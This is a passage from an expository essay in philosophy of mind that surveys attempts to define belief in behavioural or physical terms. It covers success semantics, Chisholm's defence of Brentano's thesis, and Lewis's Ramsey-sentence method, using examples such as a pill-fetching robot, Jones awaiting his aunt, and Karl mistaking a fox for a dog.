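Restoring Braithwaite's second half would avoid this result. Going indoors would serve her just as well at 99°F, so her action does not depend on the exact figure. But a companion who has read the thermometer believes it is 97.6°F and goes indoors for the same reason. To attribute this belief to the companion and only the vaguer one to the first woman, the definition has to take into account other things they would do, such as how they would answer if asked the temperature.

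### Ramsey's chicken and success semantics

Frank Ramsey had suggested a similar definition decades earlier, though only for simple cases. In his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), he gave the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. People might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous. As Engel explains, eating a poisonous caterpillar would upset the chicken's stomach, while leaving an edible one alone would mean missing a good dinner. Leaving the caterpillar alone is therefore useful if and only if it is poisonous. Ramsey generalised that any actions that are useful if and only if p is true might count as a belief that p.

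According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, the paper grew out of Ramsey's reading of Peirce and of Russell's *The Analysis of Mind*. Ramsey thought that calling a statement true adds nothing to making the statement, except perhaps emphasis or style, and he did not equate truth with usefulness. He thought the difficult question was what makes a state of mind the judgement that Caesar was murdered rather than some other judgement, and that usefulness is part of an answer.

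He also said only that this view of the chicken "might well be held", and went on to discuss beliefs that people express in words. Later philosophers extended the idea to belief in general. J. T. Whyte's 1990 paper gave the view its name, success semantics, and its central claim is this:

A belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will succeed, no matter which desires lie behind them.

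An action succeeds, in this sense, if it gets the agent what they want. The clause about desires is needed because the same action can succeed for one purpose and fail for another. In Engel's example, leaving his umbrella at home on a rainy day fails if he wants to stay dry but succeeds if he wants to dance in the rain. Since considering only one action and one desire would be misleading, Engel looks for the condition that stays the same whatever the goal.

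The pill robot has a state in its memory that guides it at pill time, and we can work out what this state means without assuming it in advance. If the robot's goal is to give the client her pills, the state leads it to fetch the contents of the second drawer, which succeeds if the pills are there and the client is at home. If its goal is to keep the pills away from a visiting toddler, it locks the second drawer, which succeeds if the pills are there and the lock works. If its goal is to count the stock, it opens the second drawer and counts, which succeeds if the pills are there and its camera is clean. The only condition common to all three is that the pills are in the second drawer, so this is what makes the belief true.

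Braithwaite's definition is a way to check whether somebody believes a given proposition, while success semantics is a way to work out which proposition a given state represents. Researchers could therefore apply success semantics to an animal's brain or a machine's memory without knowing beforehand what the states in it meant, provided that they could identify those states and the animal's or machine's goals.

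Engel, who is sympathetic to the view, thinks it works mainly for general, lasting beliefs and less well for brief beliefs about particular things. A belief that lasts only a minute may never combine with more than one desire. A defender can answer that the view concerns what the belief would lead to if the desires were different, and the robot's three goals could be hypothetical in the same way.

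The second limit is that the view covers only full beliefs. Engel imagines being 50% sure that a distant bar serves a good caipirinha, and staying at his hotel to save himself the walk. Staying gets him what he wants whether or not the bar serves one, so we can't infer the truth condition of his half-belief from his choice.

### Other things that success depends on

"Guarantees" is a strong condition. Having the pills in the second drawer does not guarantee that any of the robot's plans will succeed, because its battery must also be charged and its wheels must turn. All three goals depend on these conditions, so varying the goals will not exclude them from the truth condition. If the truth condition includes everything that success requires, then the robot's belief about the drawer is also a belief about its battery, its wheels and the floor.

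One repair uses Stalnaker's clause about other beliefs, requiring only that an action succeed if all the beliefs behind it are true. This solves the problem of the locked drawer, but nobody has a belief about everything that could go wrong. A chicken that leaves a caterpillar alone may have no belief about whether a hawk is about to seize it. Chisholm's Niagara Falls example, in which people go over the falls rightly believing that the water below is deep, also shows that one true belief does not guarantee success.

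The clause is also hard to apply to people whose beliefs conflict. At lunch Geraldine denies that her son smokes marijuana, while in other moods she is convinced that he does. If both attitudes count as beliefs, there is no world in which all her beliefs are true, so we cannot test what her actions would achieve in such a world. Stalnaker allows that a person's beliefs may be divided into separate compartments, so the test could use only the beliefs that are guiding her at the time. But an observer would first have to identify those beliefs, which already requires knowing a good deal about what Geraldine believes.

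Another repair is to treat the battery and the floor as normal conditions and leave them out of the belief, but Speaks identifies a problem with a similar move in Stalnaker's causal condition. Suppose a man sees a fire engine and believes that there is one in front of him. He is in this state partly because his retinal nerve is attached, so the causal condition seems to imply that he also believes the nerve is attached. Stalnaker could count working eyes as a background condition, but people do sometimes believe that their eyes are working, and those beliefs would then lack the right content. Likewise, the robot may also have a belief about how much charge is left. What counts as background therefore has to vary from one belief to another, and it is hard to see how to set it without already knowing what each belief is about.

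Braithwaite's definition and success semantics both allow for success by luck. If a nurse hands the robot the pills on its way to the wrong drawer, the robot succeeds although its belief is false. This case fits Braithwaite's definition because of the word "tend", since such trips usually fail. It fits success semantics because the theory is only that true beliefs guarantee success, not that every success comes from a true belief.

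Luck can be systematic, though. Imagine that someone has moved the pills to the third drawer and the robot's arm has slipped, so it always reaches one drawer too low. The two changes cancel out, and the client gets her pills every day. Whatever the robot wants to do with the pills, its actions will succeed if they are in the third drawer. Success semantics therefore seems to imply that the robot's state represents the pills as being in the third drawer, and that the state is true.

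A defender can appeal to the other things the state makes the robot do. If the robot tells a nurse that the pills are in the second drawer, she will look there and find nothing. The robot succeeds when it reaches for the pills itself, but its failure to direct the nurse suggests that the belief is false and that the faulty arm compensates for the error. The defender cannot give this reply for a robot that cannot speak and has had a crooked arm since it was built, but then it is no longer clear that the state represents the second drawer.

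### Beliefs that bear on no action

Price's belief that land once joined Britain to the Continent never affected what he did. A satisfaction-based definition can still attribute the belief to him, as long as there are actions he would take if he had suitable desires. A suitable desire is surprisingly hard to find. Suppose he wanted to win a quiz and would answer "yes" if asked whether the land had existed. That answer would win him the prize if the quizmaster thought it was correct, whether or not the land had existed.

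He needs a desire whose satisfaction depends on the prehistoric land itself, such as the wish to write only truths in his notebook. Writing that land once joined Britain to the Continent satisfies this wish if and only if it did. The wish can be satisfied even if he never finds out and feels nothing. The same desire would work for almost any belief that someone can put into words. But the result depends on what the sentence in the notebook means, which the definition does not explain, and the method does not work for creatures without language.

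Beliefs about action itself raise a different problem for Stalnaker's definition. A man in despair believes that nothing he does will ever get him what he wants. The definition implies that he cannot believe this, because in a world where it were true, none of his actions would tend to satisfy his desires. Yet people do seem to hold such beliefs, which can profoundly affect their lives, for example by keeping them in bed.

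Engel proposes a broader definition that still mentions the satisfaction of desires but also includes the mental states and inferences that cause a belief or result from it. On this definition, Price's belief shows itself when he concludes that animals could once have walked to Britain. Engel accepts that some people may be so secretive that they never reveal what they think, but he finds it incredible that a belief could neither affect anything else in a person's mind nor result from anything in it.

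This deals with the land bridge, but the definition now depends mostly on Price's inferences and very little on the satisfaction of his desires, so it is much closer to Price's own wider version. It also does not fully deal with despair, because it still requires that the man's desires would be satisfied if his belief were true. Engel would have to give the man's gloomy conclusions more weight than that requirement.

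### Necessary truths

The most serious problem for Stalnaker's definition is that mathematical truths hold in every possible world. Take Fermat's last theorem, which says that no whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two other whole numbers raised to that power. The theorem already holds in any world where a person's other beliefs are true, so adding it to those beliefs doesn't change which actions would satisfy their desires there. Anyone whose actions fit their other beliefs therefore counts as believing the theorem, including a child who has never heard of it. A false statement of arithmetic holds in no possible world, so on this definition nobody can believe it. Marcus was willing to accept this result for 3 × 17 = 61.

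Stalnaker's causal condition does not help, because he holds that a state indicating one proposition also indicates every proposition true in exactly the same worlds. Speaks shows that the problem spreads to ordinary beliefs. If p entails q, then "p" and "p and q" are true in the same worlds, so anyone who believes p also believes p and q, and therefore believes q. A detective who combined all the clues in one belief would already believe everything that follows from them, without any further reasoning.

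Stalnaker accepted that believing one proposition is the same as believing any other that is true in the same worlds, and tried to make this less strange. He suggested that reports of mathematical belief are sometimes really about sentences. When a teacher says a pupil does not believe Fermat's last theorem, she may mean the pupil does not believe that a certain sentence is true. The pupil could fail to believe this, because the sentence might have meant something else. Stalnaker also suggested that beliefs can be kept in separate compartments. A detective who keeps two clues in different compartments need not believe what follows from them jointly. Speaks grants that this seems to help explain how people can accept each axiom of a mathematical system without believing everything that follows from the axioms together.

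Hartry Field objected that people also have beliefs about what sentences mean. A pupil who has learned about powers understands the sentence that states Fermat's Last Theorem, so she believes it means that no whole number raised to a power greater than two is the sum of two others raised to that power. On Stalnaker's theory, she already believes the theorem. Together, these two beliefs entail that the sentence is true, so she should believe that too.

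Stalnaker could reply that the pupil keeps these two beliefs in separate compartments. Speaks answers that she needs only one of them, the belief about what the sentence means. Since the theorem is true in every world, the sentence is true in every world where it has that meaning. Understanding the sentence would therefore be enough to believe that it is true. Even a mathematician searching for a counterexample to the theorem would count as believing it. Speaks's argument is convincing, and the appeal to compartments does not answer it, because the argument relies on only one belief.

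Success semantics faces the same problem, since every mathematical truth holds whenever an action succeeds. But mistakes in arithmetic do frustrate people's desires. If the pill robot has to label every bottle in 17 boxes of three and prints 61 labels, it will have ten left over. A defender could try to use this fact by breaking the robot's belief that 17 times 3 is 61 into parts. The robot's successes and failures would help to settle what its symbols for 3, 17 and 61 stand for, and the way it combines the symbols would distinguish one belief about numbers from another.

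Ramsey's account of beliefs in words suggests a way to distinguish some equivalent beliefs. He held that, in the simplest case, a thinker believes that one thing stands in a certain relation to another by having names for the things and the relation suitably connected in their mind. He would not have separated every pair of equivalent beliefs this way, since he thought that calling something "red" and calling it "not not-red" express the same fact. But names and their arrangement could distinguish believing Fermat's theorem from believing a simple multiplication. The drawback is that belief would then require symbols with the right structure inside the believer, and two creatures could get what they wanted in all the same circumstances without having the same beliefs.

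## Chisholm's objections to the definitions

Stalnaker explained belief partly in terms of desire, and Price's wider version mentions hope, surprise and assent. Chisholm asked whether anyone could define belief without using any words for states of mind. He came to this question through his work on perception, where he held that perceiving something to be a tree involves taking it to be a tree, and that taking is assuming or accepting something. He therefore had to say what assuming is, and in chapter 11 of *Perceiving* (1957) he argued that nobody had managed to define it in purely physical terms. He had made much of this case in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952), and he criticised particular definitions in more detail in *Sentences About Believing* (1956).

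Chisholm started from the philosopher Franz Brentano's 1874 claim that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and no physical phenomenon is. Philosophers call this directedness "intentionality", though the word has no special connection with intending to do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, it comes from the Latin *tendere*, and the idea behind it is that a mind can aim at things as an archer aims at targets.

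Minds can also be directed at things that do not exist. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in his tub unless there was a tub. William James could believe that there were tigers in India even if there were none, but he could not then have shot one there. Brentano at first explained such cases by giving the missing object a lesser kind of existence inside the mind. Chisholm (1967), in *Intentionality*, describes one problem Brentano later saw with this idea, which is that it implies Diogenes already had an honest man in his mind, when he was looking for a real one. Chisholm restated the claim that only minds are directed at objects as a claim about sentences.

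### Three marks of an intentional sentence

Chisholm gave three marks of what he called an intentional sentence, any one of which is enough. One concerns existence:

A sentence that uses a name or description is intentional if neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the name or description applies to something, or that it applies to nothing.

"Diogenes looked for an honest man" has this mark because neither the sentence nor its negation implies that there are honest men or that there are none, but "Diogenes sits in his tub" lacks it because it implies that there is a tub.

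Ordinary reports of belief have a similar mark, which concerns truth:

A sentence with a clause that states a proposition is intentional if neither it nor its denial settles whether the clause is true.

"James believes there are tigers in India" and its denial both leave open whether there are tigers there. "He succeeded in visiting India" is not intentional, because it implies that he went. The condition about denials excludes sentences about abilities, such as "He is able to visit India", which leaves open whether he will go but whose denial implies that he won't.

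The last mark, which Chisholm credits essentially to the German logician Gottlob Frege, concerns substitution:

A sentence is intentional if replacing a name or description in it with a different one produces a sentence that does not follow from the original, even given that both refer to the same thing.

In 1944 most Americans knew that Eisenhower was in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but nobody knew in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was in command. Sentences about eating lunch are different, because if Eisenhower had lunch at noon, so did the man who would succeed Truman.

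Niel (2020), in *Intentionality and the Logico-Linguistic Commitment*, objects that the marks of existence and truth confuse intentionality with "intensionality", spelled with an s. Intensionality is a feature of language, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" apply to the same animals but differ in intension, or roughly in meaning. Niel also argues that these marks would exclude perception, since nobody can see a tub that isn't there, and he considers the substitution mark artificial. Chisholm's account offers a reply about perception, because perceiving involves taking, and taking has the truth mark. A sailor can take some rocks to be the reef whether or not they are. The first objection is a serious problem for Chisholm's reading of Brentano, who thought intentionality belonged to experiences, not sentences. It is weaker against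 Chisholm's case about belief, because the definitions Chisholm attacked also give the conditions under which sentences of a certain kind are true.

By 1967 Chisholm no longer thought that tests like these distinguish sentences about minds from other sentences. "That lady resembles a mermaid" does not imply that there are mermaids, and "The dam is high enough to prevent any future floods" does not imply that there will be floods, yet neither sentence is about a mind. Substitution can also fail in sentences about necessity. It is a necessary truth that if Dewey was Truman's successor, then Dewey was Truman's successor. Eisenhower was Truman's successor, but it is not a necessary truth that if Dewey was Truman's successor, then Dewey was Eisenhower.

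Chisholm proposed a different test. Putting "John believes that" in front of any sentence, even a truism or a contradiction, produces a sentence that might be true and might be false. "It is impossible that" fails this test, because putting it in front of "some squares are circles" produces a sentence that could not be false. But philosophers who accept certain definitions of belief would reject the test. Marcus held that nobody can believe an impossibility, so on her view "John believes that 3 × 17 is 61" could not be true, and "John believes that" would fail the test too.

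### Brentano's thesis and the cash register

In the 1957 version, Chisholm restated Brentano's thesis in two parts:

Nobody needs intentional sentences to describe what is merely physical.

To describe believing, wanting, perceiving and similar attitudes, people need either intentional sentences or terms that they do not need for describing anything non-psychological.

This version allows intentional sentences about physical things, provided that people could manage without them, so the example of the dam and the floods does not refute it. Chisholm's own example is "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston", which leaves open whether Boston will be destroyed. He replaces it with a conditional about what would happen to Boston if someone put the weapon in a suitable place. In 1952 he had treated a roof's vulnerability to future hurricanes in the same way.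 So he did not object to dispositions as such, and he paraphrased them much as the simple conditional analysis does. He thought comparisons, such as "Some lizards look like dragons", might be an exception. He might need another for sentences about necessity, if scientists cannot state the laws of nature without them.

"The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12" looks more like a report of a mental state. It has the substitution mark, since 12 is the number of months in a year, but few people would say the register knows that 7 and 5 are the number of months in a year. Chisholm replaces it with a plain conditional:

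If someone presses the keys marked "7" and "5", the register will produce a slip marked "12".

This conditional covers everything a shopkeeper is likely to mean by saying that the register knows its sums. Chisholm thought that nobody had found a similar replacement for "James believes there are tigers in India". The obvious candidates fail because they hold only if James has certain other beliefs and wishes, whereas the conditional about the register requires only that it be in working order. For example, James might carry a rifle if he went to India, but only if he wanted protection from tigers, realised he was in India and thought a rifle would help. He might say "yes" if asked whether there were tigers there, but only if he understood the question and wanted to answer honestly.

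One could try to escape the thesis by inventing new words. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, a psychologist could say that the man's "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". This sentence has none of the three marks. Chisholm mentions two similar inventions in the 1952 article, Russell's "I am cat-perceptive" and "The dog has an F-expectancy", where F stands for food. He replies that the psychologist can probably explain "F-expectancy" only by saying that an animal has one if and only if it expects food.

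A single invented word also hides how belief reports are connected with other sentences. Chisholm later pointed out that if John believes that there are unicorns, and everything he believes is true, then there are unicorns. "Unicorns" must therefore function in much the same way in the belief report as it does elsewhere. If we replaced the report with "John is unicorn-credent", the wording alone would not show why the inference is valid.

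The clause about special terms makes the thesis harder to refute, but also less striking. Botanists need the word "photosynthesis" and astronomers mostly do not, but nobody concludes from this that plants are partly non-physical, because botanists can explain photosynthesis in other terms. Needing special words for belief would be remarkable only if nobody could explain those words in other terms.

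### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument against physical definitions of belief runs as follows:

1. Ordinary reports of belief are intentional sentences.
2. Nobody needs intentional sentences to describe what is merely physical.
3. So anyone who thinks that believing consists only of physical states, behaviour and dispositions to behave should be able to say when a report of belief is true without using intentional sentences or special psychological terms.
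4. The most promising attempts to do this either give the wrong result in ordinary cases or get the right one by using a word such as "believes", "takes" or "looks for".
5. So until somebody does better, it is reasonable to think that describing belief requires intentional sentences or special terms.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, and the evidence for that step is a series of failed attempts to define belief in physical terms. These failures put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a physical definition exists, but they do not show that one is impossible. Chisholm claimed no more than this. He concluded in 1952 that "the presumption lies with the thesis of Brentano", and in 1957 that there was some justification for accepting it.

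Step 3 applies only to people who want to avoid words for states of mind. Schwitzgebel includes feelings of surprise among the dispositions that make up a belief and does not try to define surprise in physical terms, so he could accept the conclusion without changing his definition. Price could too, except where a definition of belief contains the word "believes" or something close to it.

Chisholm wrote in 1967 that if describing the psychological requires its own kind of sentence, physicalism is false. This follows if physicalism is the claim that people can state every truth in the language of physical science, but not if it is only the claim that believers are made entirely of physical parts. Something can be made of physical parts even if nobody can translate every description of it into that language.

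### Defining belief by speech

A. J. Ayer, a British philosopher, suggested that believing there are unicorns consists partly in being disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to unicorns. Chisholm replies that "refer" brings back the original problem, even though speech is a physical event that anyone can record. The sentence "In German, 'Einhorn' refers to unicorns" is itself intentional, since neither it nor its denial implies anything about whether there are unicorns. The noise "Einhorn" refers to unicorns only because German speakers use it to express something they believe, or otherwise have in mind, about unicorns.

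Ayer's suggestion therefore depends on finding an account of meaning that does not mention belief. The logician Rudolf Carnap had proposed one for the intension of a word, which is roughly the condition that something has to meet for the word to apply to it. Chisholm gives his proposal in essentially this form:

A word's intension for a speaker is the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it.

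Chisholm tests the proposal on a German speaker called Karl, who mistakes a fox for a dog. If someone asks him "Hund?", he says yes. The fox therefore meets the condition for Karl to apply "Hund" to it, so Carnap's definition implies that Karl's word "Hund" is true of this fox. But Karl means the same by "Hund" as other Germans do, and has only misidentified the animal.

Karl presumably gets dogs right most of the time, so one could define the intension by what he would apply the word to more often than not. This helps with "Hund" but gives the wrong result for other words. If this is the only fox Karl has ever met, he has never been willing to call a fox "Fuchs", so the revised definition implies that the fox does not meet his condition for "Fuchs". And if Karl believes in unicorns, and the only time he thinks he sees one it is actually a horse, the definition implies that the horse meets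 his condition for "Einhorn".

The obvious fix is to say that the intension of "Hund" is the condition Karl must *believe* an object meets before he will apply the word to it. This gives the right result for the fox, because Karl believed it was a dog. But it explains what Karl's words mean by what he believes, so it would be circular to then explain what it is for him to believe something by what his words mean. Carnap later conceded that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes".

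The definition could instead count only what Karl would say in good conditions, such as close up and in daylight. That would exclude many mistakes, but if Karl thinks that foxes are a breed of dog, he will say "Hund" of a fox even in good light. The definition would have to exclude this mistake too, and it is hard to see how it could without mentioning what Karl thinks about foxes.

The same difficulty affects any definition that relates a believer to sentences. W. V. Quine and Israel Scheffler suggested replacing "John believes that Socrates is mortal" with a sentence relating John to a piece of writing that he "believes-true". Chisholm answers that this is plausible only if the writing means that Socrates is mortal, and that it means this because people use it to express that belief. The wish to write only truths in a notebook, which helped a satisfaction-based definition cover Price's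 belief about the land bridge, depends on meaning in the same way.

### Bells, dogs and bodily states

Animals respond to signs without using language, so a definition based on signs might avoid the problem of what words mean. A dog that has often heard a bell before its dinner will respond to the bell as a sign of food. If psychologists could define "sign" in physical terms, perhaps taking something to be a dog could just be a matter of something signifying a dog.

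Chisholm warns that some descriptions of signs only sound physical. A psychologist might say, for example, that a bell makes a dog "ready for" food or makes it "behave appropriately to" food. Chisholm counts these expressions as intentional because the dog can be ready for food that never comes, just as Diogenes can look for an honest man who doesn't exist.

A more careful definition treats the sign as a substitute for the thing it signifies. On this view, the bell is a sign of food because it affects the dog in a similar way to food. It is hard to say how similar the effects must be. If sharing some effect is enough, everything is a sign of everything else, because all stimuli activate the nerves. If the bell must have all the effects of food, the dog must try to eat the bell, as the philosopher Charles Morris had noted. And if the bell must have effects that only food can have, only food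 can be a sign of food.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more complicated version, in which the sign must produce part of the response to the object, and must do so because the animal had experienced the two together. Chisholm objects that, on this definition, no announcement could signify to him that the President of the United States was about to arrive, because he had never seen the President.

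Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, applied a similar idea directly to taking, which is close to belief. Chisholm's paraphrase comes to this:

A person takes something to be a dog if and only if they are in some bodily state that they are in whenever a dog stimulates their senses.

Being alive is a state that a person must be in whenever a dog stimulates their senses, so the definition implies that everyone alive is taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach replied that the person's body must have *all* the neural properties that it has to have whenever a dog stimulates their senses. This excludes people who are merely alive, but it also implies that anyone whose senses are stimulated by a dog takes it to be a dog. Karl could then never mistake a dog for a fox, although he could still mistake a fox for a dog.

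Chisholm also considers using only those bodily states that a person is always in when a dog is stimulating them and cannot be in otherwise. He comments that, with the physiology of the time, nobody could tell whether anyone had ever taken anything to be a dog under this definition. Even with better physiology, the definition would fail because it makes Karl's mistake about the fox impossible. A definition of taking has to allow people to take other things to be dogs and to fail to take a dog to be one, but Reichenbach's versions tie the state too closely to the presence of dogs.

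Another way to weaken the connection is to say that someone who takes something to be a dog is ready to make "dog responses". The New Realists, a group of American philosophers in the early twentieth century, had said that thinking of a unicorn might merely be getting one's "unicorn responses" ready. Chisholm objects that nobody has a fixed set of unicorn responses, because how a person would respond to a unicorn depends on what else they perceive, want and believe. A collector might try to catch it, while someone who thought unicorns were dangerous would run. The same objection applies to the phrase "act as if p were true" in Price's and Marcus's definitions, although Marcus at least mentions the believer's desires.

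### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm thought expectation was the mental attitude most likely to have a physical definition, since it is one of the simplest. He tested such definitions by finding a case they got wrong, repairing them, and looking for another case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* reports that a lexicon of philosophers' jargon turned his name into a verb, "to chisholm", meaning to make repeated small alterations to a definition. He usually did this to his own definitions, but here he did it to one he expected to fail.

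Suppose Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. On the definition Chisholm proposed, Jones is in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if he met her there in that time, or disrupted if he did not. Fulfilment might be what Russell called a "yes-feeling", and disruption might be surprise.

In the 1952 version, Chisholm first points out that Jones may feel neither if he stays away from the station, so the definition should add "provided that Jones visits the station". This addition is harmless, because even a suitcase could visit a station if somebody carried it there. But Jones might visit only briefly and not be concerned about his aunt. Adding "provided that he looks for her" would deal with this, but "looks for" is the verb that made the sentence about Diogenes intentional. Even if Jones looks for her, something may distract him, or he may get the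 chance to satisfy a stronger desire. The definition would then have to mention his other desires.

Jones may look for his aunt and meet her, but take her to be somebody else. He then has no yes-feeling, and may be surprised not to find her. Or he may meet a stranger, take her to be his aunt, and have the yes-feeling anyway. The definition therefore has to say that Jones perceives that his aunt is there, or takes someone to be her. It can't refer instead to light from the aunt reaching his eyes, because that happens whether or not he recognises her.

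Even this is not enough, because Jones might go to the railway station believing it is the bus terminal. He will then be surprised if he meets his aunt there, because he expected to meet her at the railway station, and he won't be surprised if he doesn't meet her. So the definition must also mention where Jones believes he is. But Chisholm considered expectation only as a possible way to define belief, and a definition of expectation that uses "believes" cannot do that.

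Defining belief by surprise alone helps with the lottery ticket and dread cases, but not when Jones mistakes a stranger for his aunt. He is not surprised, even though his aunt has not come.

A defender could say that the definition holds only if other things are equal, and that this is true of most dispositions. A wrapped glass does not break when struck, and nobody can list everything that might protect a glass. But each of these protections, such as packing material or a thick carpet, can be described physically. The things that prevent Jones from being surprised have no obvious physical feature in common. In each case he has made a mistake, isn't looking, or wants something else more, which makes the qualification "other things being equal" more problematic for him than for the glass.

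This also explains why the repairs keep reintroducing the same few words. The definition links Jones's feelings to where his aunt is, but his feelings depend on where he thinks she is. People attribute beliefs partly because a belief can differ from the facts, as it does when the pill robot rolls to an empty drawer.

### Over Niagara Falls

Braithwaite's definition compares what an action would achieve if p were true and if p were false. It does not mention feelings, so it avoids many of the problems with Jones's definition. In a footnote, Chisholm raises three objections to it.

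Chisholm's most vivid objection concerns a man who correctly believes that the water at the base of Niagara Falls is deep. He wishes to survive a trip over the falls, and he goes over. Although his belief is true, his action does not tend to satisfy his wish, because going over the falls is very dangerous even if the water at the bottom is deep. Braithwaite's definition therefore wrongly implies that he did not believe the water was deep.

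Stalnaker's clause about other beliefs would deal with this case. The man presumably also believed that anyone who fell into deep water would be safe, and in a world where both beliefs were true he would have survived. But the clause defines one belief by reference to others, so it doesn't help someone who wants to show that Brentano was wrong. That person would have to specify in physical terms what the man's other beliefs were, and the same problem would arise for each.

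Chisholm also points out that Braithwaite leaves "wish" and "spring of action" undefined. The man wishes to survive, which may not happen, so a report of his wish is as intentional as a report of his belief. Replacing wishes with bodily needs would not solve the problem. In 1952 Chisholm had listed "need" among the words that can be used both intentionally and non-intentionally. In the non-intentional sense, a body can need a vitamin that its owner has never heard of, but such a need does not explain why anyone goes over a waterfall. The sense of "need" that does explain such actions is close to "want".

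His remaining objection is that the definition blurs the difference between believing a proposition and acting on it. The objection doesn't depend on unusual cases like the doctor with the antidote. Suppose a walker comes to a fork and has no idea which path leads to the village. She has to choose, so she goes left. Going left will tend to get her to the village if and only if that path leads there, so Braithwaite's definition implies that she believes it does. The objection would remain even if somebody found a good physical definition of wishing, so it is a problem for anyone who accepts Braithwaite's definition, including people who don't mind using mental terms.

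### Dogs and infants

Chisholm allowed that scientists might be able to describe some of the simple "expectancies" of animals and infants in terms of reinforcement and frustration, without intentional words. In 1952 he said that if physiologists could identify the state that the bell produces in a dog, without relying on the bell or on the dog's later shock, some cases of responding to a sign would turn out not to be intentional. He regarded this as a question for psychology, and in 1957 he thought nobody could yet answer it.

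He also allowed that Ogden and Richards might be right, and that someone might eventually show how to build adult human beliefs out of such expectancies. But he said that nobody had carried out this programme, and he thought that until someone did, a successful account of the dog would not provide an account of Jones.

The concession may undermine the second part of Chisholm's restated thesis. "The dog expects food" has the same marks as the sentences about Diogenes and James. If physiologists could say exactly when it was true, they would have a physical definition of at least one mental attitude, and the thesis would need an exception for dogs. Chisholm could reply that the dog's expectancy is not the same attitude as Jones's expectation, but he would then have to explain the difference.

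Dogs may also not be as simple as the concession assumes. A hungry dog may mistake a rubber bone for a real one, or leave a full bowl to chase a cat. A physiologist defining the dog's expectation of food would have to allow for both, and would need most of the changes to the definition that Jones's case required.

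## Replies that define belief and desire together

A dog that leaves a full bowl to chase a cat may expect food as firmly as any other dog but want the cat more at that moment. How a belief affects someone's actions depends on their desires, and vice versa. Philosophers usually credit this objection to Peter Geach's *Mental Acts*, published in 1957, the same year as Chisholm's *Perceiving*.

Ryle had said that a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the shed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. Geach replies, in a passage that Place quotes, that Ryle has tacitly assumed that the gardener wants the garden to flourish. A corrupt servant who wanted to ruin it might expect rain just as firmly and do none of these things. Geach also gives the example of Samuel Johnson, who once stood bareheaded in the market place at Uttoxeter as a penance. Johnson may have begun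 by waiting for a shower to start, but nobody could have told from this that he expected rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

U. T. Place, a British philosopher and psychologist who defended much of Ryle's work, thought beliefs could be dispositions despite this. He compares belief and desire to resistance and voltage in Ohm's law, which together determine the current in a wire, although neither does so alone. The comparison is a good defence of dispositionalism, but it doesn't define belief. An electrician can find a wire's resistance by connecting it to a battery of known voltage. To measure the gardener's beliefs in the same way, an observer would need to identify one of his desires without first knowing what he believed.

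### All the mental words at once

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to define several unfamiliar words together without going in a circle. In his example, a detective tells the people in a drawing room that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z the lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard these three names, but they understand them because each name stands for whoever did what the story says that person did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and no other trio did, they are X, Y and Z.

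The detective could have started with "There are three people such that" and told the same story. Logicians call this version the story's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. It contains no names that need explaining.

The same method works on a toy theory of the mind with three lines:

1. If p is true and in plain view of a person, they normally take it that p.
2. If a person takes it that p, they normally come to believe that p.
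3. If a person wants q, and believes that doing A will bring q about, they normally do A.

Replacing the mental words with variables gives the Ramsey sentence. There are three states, X, Y and Z, which a person can be in with respect to a proposition, such that:

1. If p is true and in plain view of a person, they are normally in X with respect to p.
2. Being in X with respect to p normally causes a person to be in Y with respect to p.
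3. If a person is in Z with respect to q, and in Y with respect to the proposition that doing A will bring q about, they normally do A.

If T(X, Y, Z) is short for these three lines, the definition of belief is:

A person believes that p if and only if exactly one trio of states makes T(X, Y, Z) true, and the person is in state Y of that trio with respect to p.

This definition uses variables in place of the words "takes", "believes" and "wants", so it can include as many of these variables as it needs. Chisholm's repairs kept reintroducing the words themselves, for instance to handle the case where Jones took a stranger for his aunt. Line 3 connects action to Y rather than to the facts, which allows for mistakes. It also includes Geach's point that beliefs and desires produce actions only in combination.

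Lewis proposed to do this with all the platitudes about the mind that everybody knows. The definitions would still work if a few of the platitudes were wrong, just as the detective's story would still identify the murderers if he had one of the times wrong. But if most of them were wrong, none of the mental words would refer to anything, so nobody would believe or want anything. Lewis's working hypothesis, which he said he had not tested, was that mental words mean what they would have meant if someone had introduced them in this way. He did not claim that anyone had.

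The word "normally" is important because a paralysed woman may be in state Y without acting on it. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had earlier stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic" way. The relevant role is the one that a state usually plays in creatures of the same kind. The woman can believe that it is raining because she is in a state that usually leads people to take umbrellas.

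Chisholm could still ask what makes a physical state a state "with respect to" the proposition that there are tigers in India. As Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*, Lewis answered that people use propositions to label mental states much as they use numbers to label temperatures. A room at 20 degrees does not represent the number 20. People use numbers because the relations between them match the relations between temperatures, and they use propositions because the relations between them match the ways mental states cause one another and cause behaviour.

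This answer works only if the causal roles favour one way of labelling the states, and the toy theory's roles do not. Like Stalnaker's pair of definitions, the toy theory leaves open whether the pill robot wants the client to have her pills or to go without them. Lewis thought that if two trios fitted the detective's story equally well, the detective's names would name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. A usable theory therefore needs many more than three lines.

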